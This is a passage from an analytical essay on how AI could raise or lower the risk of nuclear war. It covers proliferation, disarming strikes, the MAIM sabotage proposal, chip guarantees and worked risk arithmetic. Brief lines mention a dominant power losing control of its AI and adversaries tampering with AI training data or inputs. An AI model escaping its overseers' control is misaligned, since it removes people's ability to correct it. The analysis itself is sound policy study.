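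If Iran, South Korea and Japan all built nuclear weapons, the number of hostile pairs of nuclear-armed states would double from seven to fourteen. Proliferation tends to add hostile pairs because states with dangerous enemies have the strongest reasons to want a bomb. But the risk of nuclear war might not double, because a single war in Korea could involve several of these pairs at once. Some of the risk also exists already, since the United States could use nuclear weapons against Iran even if Iran had none.

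AI may add little to the risk of nuclear war by increasing the number of nuclear-armed states. Suppose it raised the chance of a new weapons programme from 5 to 6 per cent a year, and half of all programmes produced a bomb. After ten years, there would be on average 0.05 more nuclear-armed states than without AI. If each added two hostile pairs, with a yearly risk of war of 0.05 per cent per pair, AI would have added 0.005 percentage points to the yearly risk of nuclear war. The increase would be several times larger if one new bomb led neighbours to build their own. AI would instead lower the risk if it made allies feel safer or secret programmes easier to detect.

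### Whether more nuclear-armed states could be safer

This arithmetic rests on the assumption that a new arsenal adds danger, which the political scientist Kenneth Waltz disputed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders want to survive, and that nuclear weapons make it so obvious how destructive a war would be that even reckless leaders become careful. He thought a small arsenal would be enough to deter an attack, because an attacker could never be sure of destroying all of it. Waltz favoured a slow spread, which would give states time to adjust.

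Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their 1995 book, replied that organisations control nuclear weapons and don't always do what a rational leader would want. Military officers may favour attacking a rival before its arsenal is ready. They may also neglect to hide their weapons, or follow routines that make accidents more likely. Sagan expected these problems to be worse in new nuclear states with weak civilian control of the armed forces.

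India and Pakistan provide evidence that nuclear weapons do not always prevent fighting but may help limit it. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later, in a conflict that killed more than 1,000 people. India kept its forces on its own side of the dividing line, and the war stayed limited. In May 2025, the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days, then stopped.

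The Cold War false alarms support Sagan's account of organisations. In June 1980 a faulty chip twice caused false warnings, and both times American bomber crews followed standing instructions and started their engines. Waltz's defenders can answer that nobody launched. Sagan's fear of preventive attacks also has support, since Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 before attacking Iran. None of those countries had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. If an attacker wrongly believed that a future target had none either, it could start a nuclear war.

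Statistical studies have not settled the dispute. Some early ones found that two nuclear-armed states were far less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) and found no significant difference. There have been too few pairs of nuclear-armed states, and too few wars between states of any kind, for a firm answer.

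Waltz could also be right that the spread of nuclear weapons makes war less likely, while Sagan is right that it makes nuclear war more likely. Suppose two rivals, only one of them nuclear-armed, have a 10 per cent chance of war each year, and 1 in 1,000 such wars would turn nuclear. The yearly risk of nuclear war is then 0.01 per cent. If the second state builds a bomb, the chance of war might fall to 2 per cent, but 1 war in 50 might now turn nuclear. The yearly risk of nuclear war would rise to 0.04 per cent, four times as high, even though war would be 80 per cent less likely.

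Waltz argued that even a small arsenal deters, because an attacker would doubt it could destroy every weapon. AI weakens that argument most for new nuclear states, since better tracking would reduce an attacker's doubt far more against a state with a few launchers than against Russia or the United States. The new state might then adopt launch on warning, the kind of hasty routine that Sagan feared, with inexperienced crews running its warning systems.

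## Whether superintelligence could end the nuclear era

AI could lead to new nuclear-armed states, but superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might reduce the number of nuclear arsenals to zero or one. All nine nuclear-armed states might give up their weapons if AI could show that nobody was cheating. Or one state might use AI to destroy or neutralise the other states' weapons. Nobody has built superintelligence, so the case for either outcome rests on arguments, physical limits and a few historical parallels.

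### Disarming by agreement

A few hidden warheads matter little while other states keep large arsenals, but once every other state has disarmed, a state that secretly kept a few could dictate terms to the rest. Complete disarmament therefore needs much stricter verification than New START did. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of the world's roughly 12,200 warheads, about 120 would still be missing.

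AI could compare decades of production records, shipping data and satellite images, and find discrepancies that human auditors would miss. Satellites could not detect a warhead in a sealed vault, though, and it may be easier to find the people who know about it. Suppose 50 people know about a hidden stockpile, and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of giving it away. The chance that the secret lasts ten years is less than 1 per cent. But AI could also help a country hide the stockpile, by letting machines guard and maintain it so that fewer people need to know. If only five people knew, the secret would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

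States that disarm still know how to build a bomb. In a later crisis, each might start rebuilding for fear that another already had. If rebuilding takes six months and inspectors notice after one, other states have five months to respond. If AI-run factories cut the time to six weeks, even instant detection would leave only six weeks. Destroying stocks of enriched uranium and plutonium would slow rebuilding, but governments would have to agree to it.

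Disarmament would also require other governments to punish any state that cheats. AI could identify the violator and forecast the effects of sanctions, but it could not make those governments willing to confront a powerful state.

| Obstacle | What more intelligence could do | What would still depend on consent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden warheads | Cross-check records and suggest where to look | Access to sites, archives and staff |
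| Rebuilding in a crisis | Detect it sooner, but also speed it up | Giving up weapons-grade material |
| Enforcement | Identify the violator | Willingness to punish it |

The states that depend most on their nuclear weapons would be the hardest to persuade to give them up. The political scientist James Fearon discusses North Korea in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. North Korea has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Even perfect verification would not replace that protection. A state falling behind in AI might value its nuclear weapons even more, because it would have few other ways to resist a richer and better-armed rival.

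### Guarantees built into AI chips

Governments would be reluctant to disarm if a rival's AI might soon invent something to replace nuclear weapons. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explore a technical remedy. Manufacturers would seal a second processor into a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. This processor could give other governments proof that, for example, a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing everything else the chip had done. It could also block computations that broke the rules.

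A state could use such chips to support what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee, under which it could pull ahead in AI as long as it did not develop technology that undermined other states' nuclear deterrents. For known technologies such as missile defence, an ordinary treaty might be enough. To rule out unforeseen inventions, other states would have to monitor the state's entire research system. Aarne and Petrie think this may be more feasible than it sounds if AI on guaranteed chips does most of the research, but they expect it to be intrusive and very difficult. A state that discovered a breach might already be too far behind to do much about it.

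A balance of power guarantee would instead stop any state from getting far ahead. States could cap the computing power used for training, share their leading models, or give each bloc a way to disable many of the others' chips. Some of these measures would be easier to check, but they would take away much of the leading state's advantage. The leading state would therefore prefer a sovereignty guarantee and the others a balance of power guarantee, and states can't settle that disagreement with better hardware.

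Each government would also worry that a rival had built secret weaknesses into the chips. One solution is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of devices. Testing one device in 1,000 would give them a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1 per cent chance of detecting a batch of ten. A large secret training run would need many compromised chips, whereas a thief might need only one to extract a finished model.

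Chips that enforce an AI agreement could slow a state that wanted to break it. They would keep enforcing the old rules until the other parties approved new ones, so the state would first have to manufacture different chips, which would give its rivals time to react. But the chips would restrict only AI, and a state could still build a nuclear bomb using methods from the 1940s.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the RAND collection, doubt that traditional arms control can work for AI. Military and civilian AI often run on the same hardware and do the same things, so inspectors would have to see a state's economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to rich markets.

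### The case for a disarming strike

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the argument for the second route in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines and mobile launchers. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would enter a rival's territory undetected and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a few months might be enough.

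His main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. With a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, the US-led coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. This is good evidence that technology can destroy an army, but a disarming strike has to stop every nuclear weapon, and the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles.

In AI Frontiers, Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a more detailed case that doesn't require superintelligence. He argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks this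 could happen by the mid-2030s if AI automated most engineering and office work.

Pimpale's evidence for the savings comes from two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of producing the rockets and services they sell. If AI reduced the first two to nothing and left production costs unchanged, total costs would fall two- or threefold. Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall, and his interceptor example requires a hundredfold one. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to cut production costs by 70 to 80 per cent. That is possible, since production includes engineers' work too, and some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. A device that a satellite uses to find its orientation can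 cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

### What intelligence can't supply

The build-up would take time even if it were cheap. In his longer study, Pimpale estimates that the attacker would need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and that the build-up would take two to five years after the attacker gained a sufficient lead in AI. Putting that many into orbit in three years would mean launching about 90 a day, which rivals would notice. He suggests that an attacker could disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as data centres in space, but one successful spy could expose the plan.

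Research would also run into limits. Pimpale accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to carry out experiments. If a new weapon takes ten years, six for design and four for building and testing, AI that made design instantaneous would still leave four years. Aschenbrenner expects robots to shorten building and testing as well, but the robots would have to be built and tested first.

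Pimpale proposes satellites that fire laser pulses into the sea and could detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. If clouds independently hid each of ten submarines half the time, a satellite network would see all ten at once only about 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker would therefore need underwater drones to follow the submarines between sightings.

Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence often have no rules, because anyone can imagine a new ability to defeat any defence. He therefore looks for things that no amount of intelligence could do. If the crew of a missile launcher flips a coin to choose a road, AI can't know the choice in advance. Flipping a coin takes no advanced technology, and neither does hanging nets over a road or building decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence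 for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's related argument that AI may do more to deceive an enemy than to reveal its weapons.

States could also preserve deterrence by changing where they hide their nuclear weapons or how they deliver them. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could hide in large lakes such as Lake Baikal, where enemy navies couldn't follow. Fearon suggests that a state facing a near-perfect missile shield might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's country, perhaps by the same routes as drugs. Those bombs would still deter the rival, but a technical fault or a thief could set one off in a city in peacetime.

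No government could rehearse a disarming strike. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* for the magazine Foreign Affairs, discussed this problem on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Lalwani imagined telling a president that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty, and asked whether the president would believe it. The attacker couldn't test malicious software on the rival's command network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of an attack. A simulation would include only the defences the attacker knew about. Superintelligence might make better forecasts than humans, but a president would have no past disarming strikes to check them against.

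Being wrong would also be disastrous, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Destroying the enemy's government might not stop the submarine's captain from firing them. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if an attack has destroyed the country.

Experts disagree about whether an imperfect strike could still be worthwhile. Many academics think the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters once a few warheads can get through. US policymakers have long valued damage limitation because they see losing two cities as very different from losing twenty.

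Lalwani and Winter-Levy think the outcome depends on whether AI improves an attacker's weapons faster than the defender can adapt. They think the defender has the advantage but worry that it could temporarily lose it. A defender can easily see a rival's satellite network, which takes years to build, but it can't see software that suddenly extracts more from existing data, so it might not know that its launchers had become easier to find. For large and varied arsenals such as Russia's, physical limits and the attacker's inability to rehearse still make a confident disarming strike unlikely.

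Even a state that could win may choose not to attack. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want another war and doubted the public would accept one. This is only limited reassurance, because the United States had too few atomic bombs at first to guarantee an easy victory. The monopoly also ended, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points to the arms race that followed and to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even.

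### Why expectations could start a war first

A government that expects to lose its deterrent in two years has a reason to act while it still has one. Suppose it believes a preventive attack would do it 30 per cent as much harm as domination by a rival. If the attack were certain to work, it would seem worthwhile once the government put the chance of domination above 30 per cent. If the attack had an even chance of working, the threshold would be 60 per cent. The government would act on its own estimate, even if the true chance were 5 per cent.

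Karl Mueller of RAND argues in another chapter of the RAND collection that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can do. He adds that fear alone isn't enough for war, because a government must also decide that attacking is wise. China, for example, might prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then copy them. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the incentive for preventive war is strongest when the leading state can't credibly promise not to dominate the others.

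Two other contributors to the collection disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before very advanced AI arrives, when nobody knows how far rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing itself is dangerous because companies and governments cut corners. If the uncertain period lasted ten years with a 1 per cent chance of war each year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent. A race that shortened the period to two years would reduce the total risk only if the yearly chance stayed below about 5 per cent. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which governments may be least willing to offer when they are racing.

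Agreed disarmament could also create dangers before it was complete. Before the first inspection, each government would have a reason to hide a few warheads in case others did the same. As arsenals shrank, they would become more vulnerable to a surprise attack, especially if AI had made the remaining weapons easier to track. A state that expected to be weak without nuclear weapons might try to settle a territorial dispute by force while it still had them.

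### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to manage these fears. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert interference, escalate to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try.

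In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage is already plausible because the largest data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, most AI laboratories have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They suggest that states deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI develops the next generation of AI without human help. They also recommend that states discuss their limits, let others verify their activities, and avoid sudden efforts to make their projects immune to sabotage.

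Critics doubt that a government could tell when a rival was making a bid for AI dominance. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Suppose a government watches 20 foreign AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If its spies detect a real bid 90 per cent of the time and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the other projects, about two thirds of the projects they flag will be innocent. Attacking one of those could start the conflict that the threat of attack was supposed to prevent.

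The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project rivals sabotage. If sabotage worked 80 per cent of the time, a state that kept racing would still have a 20 per cent chance of success, while stopping would leave it with none. The threat would deter only if sabotage also did serious damage beyond the project. But the more damage it did, the more likely the victim would be to retaliate, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

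Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and other states would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. They also argue that sabotage would be tempting whether or not anyone adopted their plan, so the only choice is whether the threats have agreed limits. This is a good argument for discussing limits, but it is less convincing on escalation, because if a state has protected itself against cyberattacks, its rivals must either give up or bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals.

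Mueller has since argued for nearly the opposite approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI resilient enough that an attack would achieve little. The idea comes from the Cold War, when weapons that could survive a first strike reduced the pressure to strike first. But missile silos protected a state's ability to retaliate, whereas a well-protected AI project might also let it disarm others. The strategy would reassure rivals only if they believed they could survive finishing second in AI development.

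Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. The chip guarantees that Aarne and Petrie describe might make it possible to check those assurances.

### One dominant power and no nuclear weapons

If one state gained a decisive lead, disarmed every rival and then gave up its own nuclear weapons, the world would eventually be safer, judged only by the yearly probability of nuclear war. The dominant state could prevent anyone from rebuilding, which would solve the enforcement problem that remains under an agreement among equals. Aschenbrenner hopes that a group of democracies with a healthy lead could similarly use that lead to stop new weapons of mass destruction from spreading.

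Trying to use superintelligence to end the nuclear era could add more risk of nuclear war than it removes. Suppose the attempt carries a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war and then removes the risk for good. If the risk would otherwise have been 0.5 per cent a year, it would take about ten years for the risk avoided to equal the risk of the attempt. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would take about 50. Both figures assume that the power made dominant by superintelligence stays dominant and never needs nuclear weapons again.

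The danger to everyone else might also grow. Winter-Levy describes nuclear deterrence as a check on even very powerful states, because they can't push a nuclear-armed rival too far without risking disaster. Without that check, smaller states and the dominant power's own citizens would depend on its goodwill. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police would no longer have to fear a coup or a revolt. He argues that this is why democracies should win the race, but Fearon doubts that any safeguards would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such power. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the winner could lose control of the AI.

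Dominance might be less complete than either side imagines. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. A dominant power might also replace nuclear weapons with something worse. Aschenbrenner imagines poison-carrying drones the size of mosquitoes and diseases that kill on command, and attacks with either would not count as nuclear war.

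Someone who cares only about preventing nuclear war could therefore prefer a single AI power, provided it could take control without starting one. Someone who also fears permanent tyranny might instead prefer that several states keep small, secure arsenals, even if that means accepting some risk of nuclear war every year. A reliable sovereignty guarantee would make this second arrangement more tolerable, because one state could lead in AI without taking away the weapons that let others refuse its demands.

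## Adding the channels up

Superintelligence might end the nuclear era, or its arrival might provoke a war, and either would outweigh AI's other effects on nuclear risk. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND study, largely sets superintelligence aside because it would make the world unrecognisable. The study concentrates on AI that improves greatly by 2040 but still makes mistakes. For that kind of AI, an analyst can estimate how much each channel changes the risk from each pathway, then add up the changes.

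| Channel | Pathways it mainly affects | Likely direction | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning software | False alarms | Lower, unless people over-trust it or states keep more weapons on alert | Tests on sensor data |
| Advice to leaders | Crises | Unclear | Simulations and surveys |
| Verification | First strikes, crises | Lower, over years | Use in civilian safeguards |
| Tracking and hacking | All three | Higher, mainly for small arsenals | Calculations, and tests on ordinary networks |
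| Missile defence | All three | Lower for a single missile, higher where a shield threatens retaliation | Calculations and interception tests |
| More nuclear-armed states | All three | Small in either direction | Argument |

None of this evidence measures the probability of nuclear war. A filter that removes 80 per cent of false tracks, for example, doesn't remove 80 per cent of the risk from false alarms. The analyst has to use judgement to estimate the percentages, so it helps to know which ones matter most.

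### A worked example

Take an invented baseline risk of 1 per cent a year: 0.2 percentage points from false alarms, 0.5 from escalating crises and 0.3 from deliberate first strikes. If AI changes these by the proportions f, c and s, the net effect in percentage points is:

net effect = 0.2f + 0.5c + 0.3s

If AI halves the risk from false alarms (f = −0.5) and changes nothing else, the total falls by 0.1 points. A 20 per cent rise in the risk from crises cancels that reduction, and a 30 per cent rise leaves the total higher than it would be without AI.

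| False alarms | Crises | First strikes | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50% | No change | No change | 0.90% |
| −50% | +20% | No change | 1.00% |
| −50% | +30% | No change | 1.05% |
| −25% | +20% | No change | 1.05% |
| −100% | +30% | No change | 0.95% |
| −50% | −10% | +50% | 1.00% |

Halving the risk from false alarms is a generous assumption for a sensor filter, which might have prevented only one of the four serious American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. If all four were equally dangerous, the filter would cut that risk by a quarter, and a 10 per cent rise in the risk from crises would cancel the gain. A monitor that caught faults in the warning computers might have prevented two of the four, which would justify the assumption of halving.

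In this example, whether AI raises or lowers the total risk depends mostly on how it affects crises. Changing the crisis risk by 10 per cent moves the total by 0.05 points, compared with 0.03 for first strikes and 0.02 for false alarms. AI that eliminated false alarms would lower the total by only 0.2 points, and a 40 per cent rise in the crisis risk would cancel that.

But crises matter most here only because the example gives them the largest share of the risk. The next table keeps first strikes at 0.3 points and divides the rest differently.

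| Baseline from false alarms | Baseline from crises | Rise in crisis risk that cancels a halving of false-alarm risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.6 points | 8% |
| 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 20% |
| 0.35 points | 0.35 points | 50% |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 125% |

The sign depends on the ratio between the pathways, not on the total, and nobody has measured that ratio.

The most likely result can also differ from the average. Say AI halves the false-alarm risk, and there is an 80 per cent chance that it has no effect on crises and a 20 per cent chance that it doubles the risk from them. The total risk will then probably fall to 0.9 per cent but may rise to 1.4 per cent. The average is 1 per cent, the same as without AI, so someone could think AI will probably lower the risk and still expect no benefit on average.

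### The part of the sum outside nuclear forces

AI could raise the crisis risk without any nuclear force adopting it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026), a former US arms control official, sees the greatest danger where conventional war meets nuclear deterrence. Leaders in such a war want to win the conventional fight, but they also need to keep their opponent from using nuclear weapons. AI that picks targets for the conventional fight might choose a command post that also controls nuclear missiles, and a strike on it might convince the opponent that it was about to lose those missiles.

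Human planners could make the same mistake. Ford worries that AI would make it harder for leaders to follow their own battle plans and stop such an attack. The number of targets adds to the problem. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. If one target in 1,000 also served an opponent's nuclear forces, a campaign of that size would hit ten such targets. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so we can't tell from that war how a nuclear-armed opponent would react.

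### What simple addition leaves out

The sum treats the three pathways as separate, but a change in one can affect another. Some of these interactions are small. In the 2013 model of inadvertent war, about half the false-alarm risk arose during crises. If AI halved that risk but made crises 30 per cent more common, the false alarms in the extra crises would raise the total only from 1.05 to 1.065 per cent.

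A change in alert levels would matter much more. If fear of AI tracking led states to keep more missiles ready to launch, and this doubled the chance that a false alarm ended in war, the false-alarm risk would return to 0.2 points, erasing the whole benefit of the better warning software.

AI can also leave leaders less time to decide. AI Frontiers argues that hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That could more than cancel the minute or two that faster analysis saves. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because missiles from nearby submarines already leave leaders about as little time.

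An AI system that benefits one side can frighten its rival, whether or not the technology works. Geist and Lohn warn that AI could be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". Rivals would also find it hard to check how well a system works. In 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive samples that revealed the first Soviet nuclear test, and some US officials still refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that governments are unlikely to have comparable evidence about a rival's AI. They might therefore panic over a system that doesn't work or overlook one that does.

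Experts disagree about whether it matters who has the advantage. In *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, Kroenig (2021) expects new technology to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies adopt it. Geist and Lohn think better intelligence could reassure everyone by making surprise attacks harder to prepare, but only if all sides have equal access to it, their intentions are benign and their confidence in it is justified. Otherwise the weaker side would feel exposed. The United States wants to be able to track a minor nuclear power's mobile launchers, and Russia and China fear that the same technology will later threaten their own. Both views could be right about different pathways, since an American lead might deter a deliberate attack on an ally but make China or Russia act more hastily in a crisis.

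Benefits that need several states to cooperate are also less likely to arrive than harms that one state can cause alone. If Geist and Lohn's three conditions were independent and each had an even chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight. But some benefits need no cooperation. For example, a country that avoids a false alarm also protects its rival. *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (Sethi, 2026) lists other steps a state could take alone, such as physically separating its launch commands from its warning and decision-support systems.

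The nine nuclear-armed states will adopt AI in different ways, and one of them could cancel the gains of the other eight. Suppose eight states cut their combined share of the false-alarm risk from 0.18 to 0.09 points, while the ninth automates its response and raises its share from 0.02 to 0.12. The total would rise from 0.20 to 0.21 points. According to Sethi, states that fall behind in AI might also plan to use nuclear weapons earlier in a war to compensate.

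The effects can spread from one rivalry to another. Geist and Lohn point out that during the Cold War, five of the six nuclear-armed states regarded the Soviet Union as their main enemy. Now an American system aimed at North Korea could lead China to build more missiles, which might worry India, and India's response might worry Pakistan.

### How the sign could change over time

Adding up the channels gives AI's net effect on the risk of nuclear war at only one point in time. Horowitz argues that optimists and pessimists about AI could each be right at different times, because people's trust in a new technology rarely matches its performance. He describes three stages.

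In the first stage, people trust AI too much. This does little harm if the technology disappoints and armed forces never adopt it. If they do adopt it, operators stop looking for its errors, and leaders who think it gives them better surveillance may take more risks in a crisis. Horowitz considers this stage the most dangerous.

Next, people trust AI too little, because their expectations collapse after failures even though the technology keeps improving. Horowitz compares this to the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though faster-firing ones already worked well. A military at this stage might reject software that would have exposed a false alarm.

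In the final stage, calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance. People use AI where it works and check it where it doesn't.

The worked example can show how the sign might change. The figures are again invented.

| Stage | Trust compared with performance | Main danger | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | Too high | People accept errors and take chances | 1.05% |
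| Under-trust | Too low | Useful software goes unused | 1.00% |
| Calibration | About right | The errors that remain | 0.90% |

Participants in Geist and Lohn's 2017 workshops similarly thought that the riskiest time would come just after AI gained a new ability, and that AI would eventually make fewer errors than people.

According to Horowitz, the risk a state takes during these stages depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces. The least confident states may therefore automate early, when over-trust is most likely. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their own officers may want fewer people between themselves and a launch.

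The Soviet Union's Perimeter system partly supports this account. The Soviet arsenal was large, so a shortage of weapons can't explain why Moscow built a semi-automated way to retaliate. Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, attributes Perimeter to the lack of a clear succession and of trust between civilian leaders and the military. He suggests that a similar leader today might want an AI copy of their judgement to take over after their death. To be confident in its second-strike forces, a state therefore also has to be confident that someone will be able to give the order.

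### Whether trust would really settle

Horowitz calls his curve notional, and some technologies have had no period of hype. Expectations of DVD players, for instance, rose steadily as the players improved. He also accepts that trusting AI slightly too little could be useful in missile warning, because it would keep officers alert.

To learn how far to trust warning software, officers need to see it fail as well as succeed. At the American rate of 2.7 serious warnings a year, software that misjudged one in 100 of them would make such a mistake about once every 37 years, so most officers would never see one. The survey experiment modelled on Petrov's case suggests that simulated failures could provide this experience, but real organisations don't always learn so fast. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines in response to a false warning, then did so again three days later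 after a second one.

Organizations can also draw the wrong lesson from accidents. Horowitz warns of "adoption backsliding", in which an early accident turns a bureaucracy against a whole technology, including the parts that work. Secrecy limits learning too, because American officers can't learn from a Russian failure they never hear about. And learning from accidents couldn't prevent a nuclear war if the first serious accident started it.

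The account also assumes that AI changes slowly enough for people to learn its limits. In 2026 one OpenAI model never broke into the British government's hardest test network, while a later one did so in every completed run. If users need three years to understand a system and developers replace it every year, users never learn how far to trust the one they have. A military could keep the same version for a decade, as it does with much of its nuclear equipment. But opponents would then have a decade to learn how to fool it, so its performance could get worse even if nobody changed its software. Geist and Lohn describe how an adversary could tamper with training data, or alter a system's inputs in ways too subtle for a human to notice.

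Horowitz considers moderate progress more dangerous than very fast or very slow progress. Fast progress might fix faults before they cause accidents, and slow progress would discourage militaries from using AI at all. This argument is plausible for warning software but, as Horowitz recognises, not for AI that finds hidden launchers, because faster progress there makes retaliation less certain.

Calibration wouldn't remove that danger either. A government that correctly judged its tracking system to be excellent might be more willing to strike than one that doubted it. Its rival would also become less confident in its own forces, and so might take the risks with AI that Horowitz expects from vulnerable states. AI therefore partly determines second-strike confidence, which in turn affects how states use AI.

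### Where the experts stand

Participants in Geist and Lohn's 2017 workshops fell into three camps. "Complacents" doubted that AI could do the tasks that would upset deterrence, such as telling real launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" feared that it could, or that rivals would believe it could. "Subversionists" expected opponents to trick AI, which might reassure a state trying to hide its launchers but also help an attacker hide a launch.

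More recent positions differ mainly in which uses of AI they cover and what they assume about how states will behave. Cox and Williams (2021) argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) argues that proper use of AI would reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making second-strike forces more resilient, but that improper use could be catastrophic.

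| Position on the net effect | Who holds it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| AI can strengthen stability | Cox and Williams, Kroenig | For Kroenig, the United States and its allies adopt it |
| It depends on how militaries use AI | War on the Rocks, Chatham House | People understand its limits |
| It changes over time | Geist and Lohn, Horowitz | Systems mature and trust adjusts |
| Risks probably outweigh benefits | Shanahan | AI speeds up decisions or reduces human involvement |
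| AI makes war more likely | AI Frontiers | Arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed continue |
| No single answer | Federation of American Scientists | Analysts judge each use separately |

Most writers on this subject may be pessimists. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, used a chatbot to search for publications since 2022 and found that most took a negative view of AI in nuclear weapons systems. But Lin left out writing by or about the US military and set aside uses in arms control and verification, where favourable views are probably more common. A count of opinions is also weak evidence about risk, since authors who cite the same few studies can repeat the same mistakes.

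Shanahan, who is often counted among the pessimists, thinks the risks of greatly accelerating nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in launches, are likely to outweigh the benefits. But he also sees possible gains in early warning, verification and warhead safety. Peters, who wants American planners to use more AI, gives almost the same warning about reducing human involvement. The two differ more over how far to trust AI in the analysis that comes before a decision.

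The data give strong grounds for suspending judgement, as Horowitz accepts. The meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists reached no single view, and its report recommends specifying the task, the system and the human role before judging the risk. But governments still have to decide which systems to buy, and choosing to keep today's systems also carries risks.

The comparison with today's systems explains part of the disagreement. Long thinks AI would add only modestly to the risk of false alarms, because existing warning systems are partly automated and can fail too. Ford makes a similar point about AI advice to presidents. It might be worse than days of discussion with experts, but after a warning of attack a president would have only a few minutes and a limited set of prepared options. Ford can therefore favour AI advice in the Situation Room and still fear that AI will make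 nuclear war more likely overall, because it could raise the risk from conventional wars by more than better advice lowers it.

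## What to observe to tell which way AI is pushing

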